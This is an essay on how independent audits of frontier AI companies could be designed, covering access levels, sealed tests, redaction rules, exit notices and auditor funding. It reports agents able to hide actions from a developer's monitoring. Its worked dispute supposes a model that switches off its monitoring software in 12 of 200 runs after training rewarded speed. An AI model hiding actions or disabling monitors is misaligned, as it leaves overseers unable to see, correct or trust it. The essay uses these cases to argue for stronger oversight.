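- systems behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or user data, or tampering with them
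- social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Auditors would assess the company as a whole, because accurate findings about one model can give a misleading picture of the company. The developer may have chosen its best-behaved model for the audit, or may loosen a filter the week after. It may also protect its model weights much less well than its customer service. An audit of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 could have missed the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Auditors would therefore also study how the company makes safety decisions and how it uses its computers, which can reveal an undisclosed training run.

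*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, plus company statements | Any deliberate concealment |
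| 2 (moderate) | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody anticipated |

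The plan recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 still need technical research.

The developer should give the auditor enough time, computing power and staff, and should not be able to watch or influence the tests. An independent mediator would settle disputes about what the auditor may see. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the developer, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence.

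The proposed independence rules would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. Fees could not depend on the audit's result, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Because an auditor paid a fixed fee may still hope for the next contract, the proposal also calls for other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

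The developer's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The report would list anything the audit left out and why, including any refusal of access. Arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions.

### Who has tried parts of the plan

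METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report has been counted among the first level 1 audits. No developer appears to have announced a level 2 audit. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is speeding up came close to level 2 in its length and interviews, but addressed only one question.

Brundage also founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as closer to a think tank than an audit firm, though it plans some pilot audits. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if customers and insurers start demanding audits, and employees of leading AI companies.

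OpenAI has come closest to adopting the proposed publication rules. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

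Apollo may publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can therefore block publication of interview evidence that Apollo cannot establish independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

These terms are a clear improvement on those of METR and Redwood Research's summer review at OpenAI, which let the evaluators publish only a summary of their 61-page report to OpenAI and did not let them disclose redactions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

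Other commitments are looser. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator may not have to use one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments only "where appropriate" in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

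### Why a right to publish depends on access

An evaluator that is free to publish all its findings may still find very little if its access is shallow. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the depth of access limits what an auditor can discover.

| Type of access | What the auditor can use | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
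| Black-box | Prompts and the model's outputs | Failures that the auditor's own prompts happen to trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise measurements and some hidden weaknesses |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | Rare failures, and dangerous abilities that more training would bring out |
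| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Where a problem began and what the developer's tests missed |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* combines levels of model access and information into three packages. Black-box access with little information might suit a small update to an existing model, while grey-box access with substantial information might suit a large jump in ability. White-box access with full information would suit a model whose release depends on the test. The paper treats time as a separate part of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week of access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

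Readers need to know how deep an evaluator's access was, because two evaluators can truthfully publish the same sentence, "We found no dangerous ability", on evidence of very different strength. Suppose readers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. An evaluator with a week of black-box access would detect that ability 30 percent of the time, and one with months of white-box access would detect it 90 percent of the time. Neither raises false alarms. If the first evaluator finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to 15 percent, but if the second finds nothing, it falls to about 2 percent.

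The number of tests also limits what an auditor can conclude. If an auditor runs 300 independent, representative tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. That would allow 10,000 failures in a million uses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report the claim their tests can support instead of reporting only that nothing went wrong. The 1 percent limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are very hard to apply outside the specific settings of a test.

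Developers can also benefit from giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator with little time and information may mistake the result of a faulty test for evidence of a dangerous ability, and the developer then has to respond to a false alarm.

### Testing a model while both sides keep their secrets

Deep access is hard to agree on because both sides have secrets to protect. Most outside tests run through an interface on the developer's computers, so the developer could record the evaluator's questions. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could verify it.

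The simplest of three proposed safeguards is a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary.

A second approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model that would change if anyone altered the model. It can then prove that the model with this fingerprint got a certain score on a test, while keeping the weights secret. In the auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, however, the developer sees the whole test, so the evaluator gets no privacy. These proofs also take too much computing power for routine use on large models.

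The third approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. A test would work roughly like this:

1. Both sides inspect the test program and agree on what it may release, such as a single score.
2. The chip gives both sides proof that it is running that exact program.
3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
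4. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined demonstrated this in 2024, but on a very small scale. They tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, and used five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a confidential test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would often want to hide. In a more realistic test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The collaborators published the method but no score.

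So these techniques can protect a test without getting its result published. If someone compares the released model with the one submitted for testing, a fingerprint can show that they are the same, but not that the developer has no other, more dangerous model. An enclave runs a test correctly even if the questions are bad, and it does not show whether managers ignored a warning.

Sealed tests also work poorly for investigations, because both sides have to agree on the questions in advance. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood discovered that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name only by reading a large set of records. Secrecy from the developer can also limit what auditors find. After an early audit by the team that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach.

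### Matching each safeguard to a failure

Even when an auditor has good access, a developer can hide an unfavorable evaluation, most easily by never mentioning it. Suppose a model is dangerous, and three evaluators each have an independent 60 percent chance of detecting the danger. There is a 78 percent chance that at least one will miss it, so the developer will usually have a clean report to publish. If the developer published only that report, a public register of audits begun would show that two others were missing.

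*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. The tracker would expose missing reports only if it also listed audits as they begin, with the auditor's name, the model, the questions and the expected end date. A code name could stand for an unannounced model. Recording the tests and pass criteria in advance would also stop a developer from redefining success after seeing the results.

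Publishing an agreement's terms reveals hidden limits on scope. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, published dates let critics see that the agreement excluded the attack on OpenAI's own network. Publishing the terms before the work starts lets critics object while the scope can still change. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and the limits on access and publication. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues for reporting such context because companies have strong incentives to game audits.

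Fixed redaction criteria make it harder for a developer to remove findings just because they are inconvenient. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It recommends that evaluators withhold dangerous test material and attack methods from the public but still describe how they built and checked their tests. A contract could similarly let the developer remove details of how its model works but require the report to keep what the model did, how often it did it, and how serious it was.

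The developer and the auditor can still disagree about whether a redaction is justified. A reader employed by neither would compare the full and redacted texts and decide within a few days. For METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, such a reader could have judged whether each missing passage would have helped a rival.

An exit notice would prevent either side from quietly abandoning an audit by stating the date, who ended the work and whether any serious finding remained unresolved. Publicly traded American companies follow a similar rule. When a financial auditor resigns or the company dismisses it, the company must report this within four business days, disclose certain disagreements, and ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The notice would also give an AI auditor leverage, because a developer that offers poor access would have to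 consider how a public resignation would look.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Each developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By the paper's estimate, a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the auditors, and move them to another company after a set period. This resembles the Gujarat experiment, but without the repeat measurements that kept auditors there accurate.

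Evaluators can depend on developers for future jobs and access as well as money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the developer halfway through an evaluation and also worries about being invited back. He argues that the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current report. A fund would help with access only if it also decided who got it next. The forum's own open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer, but those conditions would not rule out a job offer either.

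Some findings, such as a working method for making a weapon, are too dangerous to publish even with careful redaction. The agreement should let the auditor send the full evidence for these findings to a regulator without the developer's consent. California's law doesn't protect evaluation providers against retaliation, so the contract has to include that protection. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for auditors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Because a regulator could also conceal findings, the auditor should be free to announce that it has sent a report, even if it cannot describe the contents.

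### A dispute ten days before release

Suppose an auditor is testing a model that its developer plans to release in ten days. In 12 of 200 test runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it. Training records suggest it does this because a new training method rewarded it for speed, and the monitor slowed it down. The developer says the method is a trade secret and asks the auditor to delete the whole finding.

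| Clause in the agreement | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides enter the audit in a public register before it starts | The developer publishes a clean report from another evaluator and never mentions this one | Readers know about the audit and can ask for its result |
| The auditor may see the training records behind any failure | The developer blames the 12 runs on a faulty test, and the auditor cannot show otherwise | The auditor can point to a likely cause |
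| Both sides publish the scope and limits | Readers think the audit covered the whole company | Readers know that it covered one model |
| The developer may remove how a method works, but not what the model did | The whole finding disappears as a trade secret | The method disappears, but "12 of 200 runs" stays |
| A second reader settles disputes within three days | The developer decides, or the argument continues past the release | The auditor has a ruling before the release |
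| Anyone who ends the audit early must announce it within two days | The developer cancels the audit, and no report appears | The public learns that the audit ended with a serious finding unresolved |
| A fund pays the auditor and assigns its next work | The auditor risks losing future contracts by insisting | The developer cannot take away the next contract |
| The auditor may send the full evidence to a regulator | Only the developer and the auditor know | The regulator can examine the training method |

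With every clause in place, the auditor reports the finding to the developer and the regulator on day 1. The developer objects on day 2, and the second reader receives both texts on day 3. On day 6 the reader rules that the training method is a real secret but the model's behavior is not. The auditor publishes on day 7, three days before the planned release, so customers learn that the model sometimes disables its monitor while the training method stays secret from competitors.

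Removing one clause can make several others ineffective. If the developer can cancel the audit in secret, the redaction rules have no report to apply to. If the auditor never sees the training records, its right to publish protects a weak finding that the developer can easily dismiss. If the auditor fears losing its next contract, it may never ask for a second reader. In the earlier redaction example, the evaluator gave up a passage worth 3 when it saw a 20 percent risk of losing future access. If a fund cut that risk to 5 percent, the expected loss would fall from 4 to 1, less than the passage is worth, and the evaluator would insist on keeping it.

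None of these clauses stops the release. The developer could even bring it forward to day 3, before the second reader has ruled. The agreement therefore needs another clause that bars the developer from releasing the model while a dispute over a serious finding is open. The ruling takes only three days, so any delay would be short. After the ruling, only the developer or a regulator with the power to block the model could keep it off the market.

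The second reader might sometimes side with the developer. For instance, if the report explained exactly how to switch off the monitor, the reader could reasonably keep that explanation private until the developer had fixed the flaw. The report would still tell customers that the flaw existed.

### Cost, leaks, scarce auditors and unwelcome discoveries

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. A level 2 audit is estimated to cost $1 million or more, so a $10 million contribution to the proposed fund could pay for up to ten. A startup could find even a level 1 audit expensive, and *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that some startups might give up on launching a product. Staff time may matter more to a developer than fees, since its staff have to find records, arrange secure access and answer questions.

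Leaks are a more serious concern, because a second reader and a regulator would both see what the developer most wants to protect. An evaluator that works for several developers could also accidentally pass on what it has learned. The usual precautions include temporary accounts, escorts, and access only to the records a person needs. A second reader could work under the same conditions and see only the disputed pages.

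There may be too few auditors to do the work. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years, and covers one risk area. The same effort for each of the four risk areas at the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 48 person-years per round. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025. They could perhaps manage one round a year, but a round for every new model, at four a year, would take 192 person-years. The paper suggests training academic researchers and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. Until there are more auditors, it makes sense to save the deepest audits for the most capable models.

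The hardest objection to answer is that developers may stop looking for problems if they have to publish what they find. Suppose a test costs a developer 1 and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a flaw. Finding the flaw early saves the developer 15, but publicity about it costs 20. The test is worth 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2 if the result stays private, and 0.2 × (15 − 20) − 1 = −2 if the developer must publish immediately. In the second case, a developer that cares only about these costs and savings will not run the test.

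Giving the developer time to repair the flaw before publication reduces the problem. If that cuts the developer's loss from publicity from 20 to 5, the test is worth 0.2 × (15 − 5) − 1 = 1, and the developer runs it. Auditors can also decide which tests a developer must run and report any that it skipped. This works for dangers that auditors already know to look for, but an engineer at the company may be the only person who suspects a new kind of danger. Auditors cannot report a skipped test that nobody outside the company has thought of.
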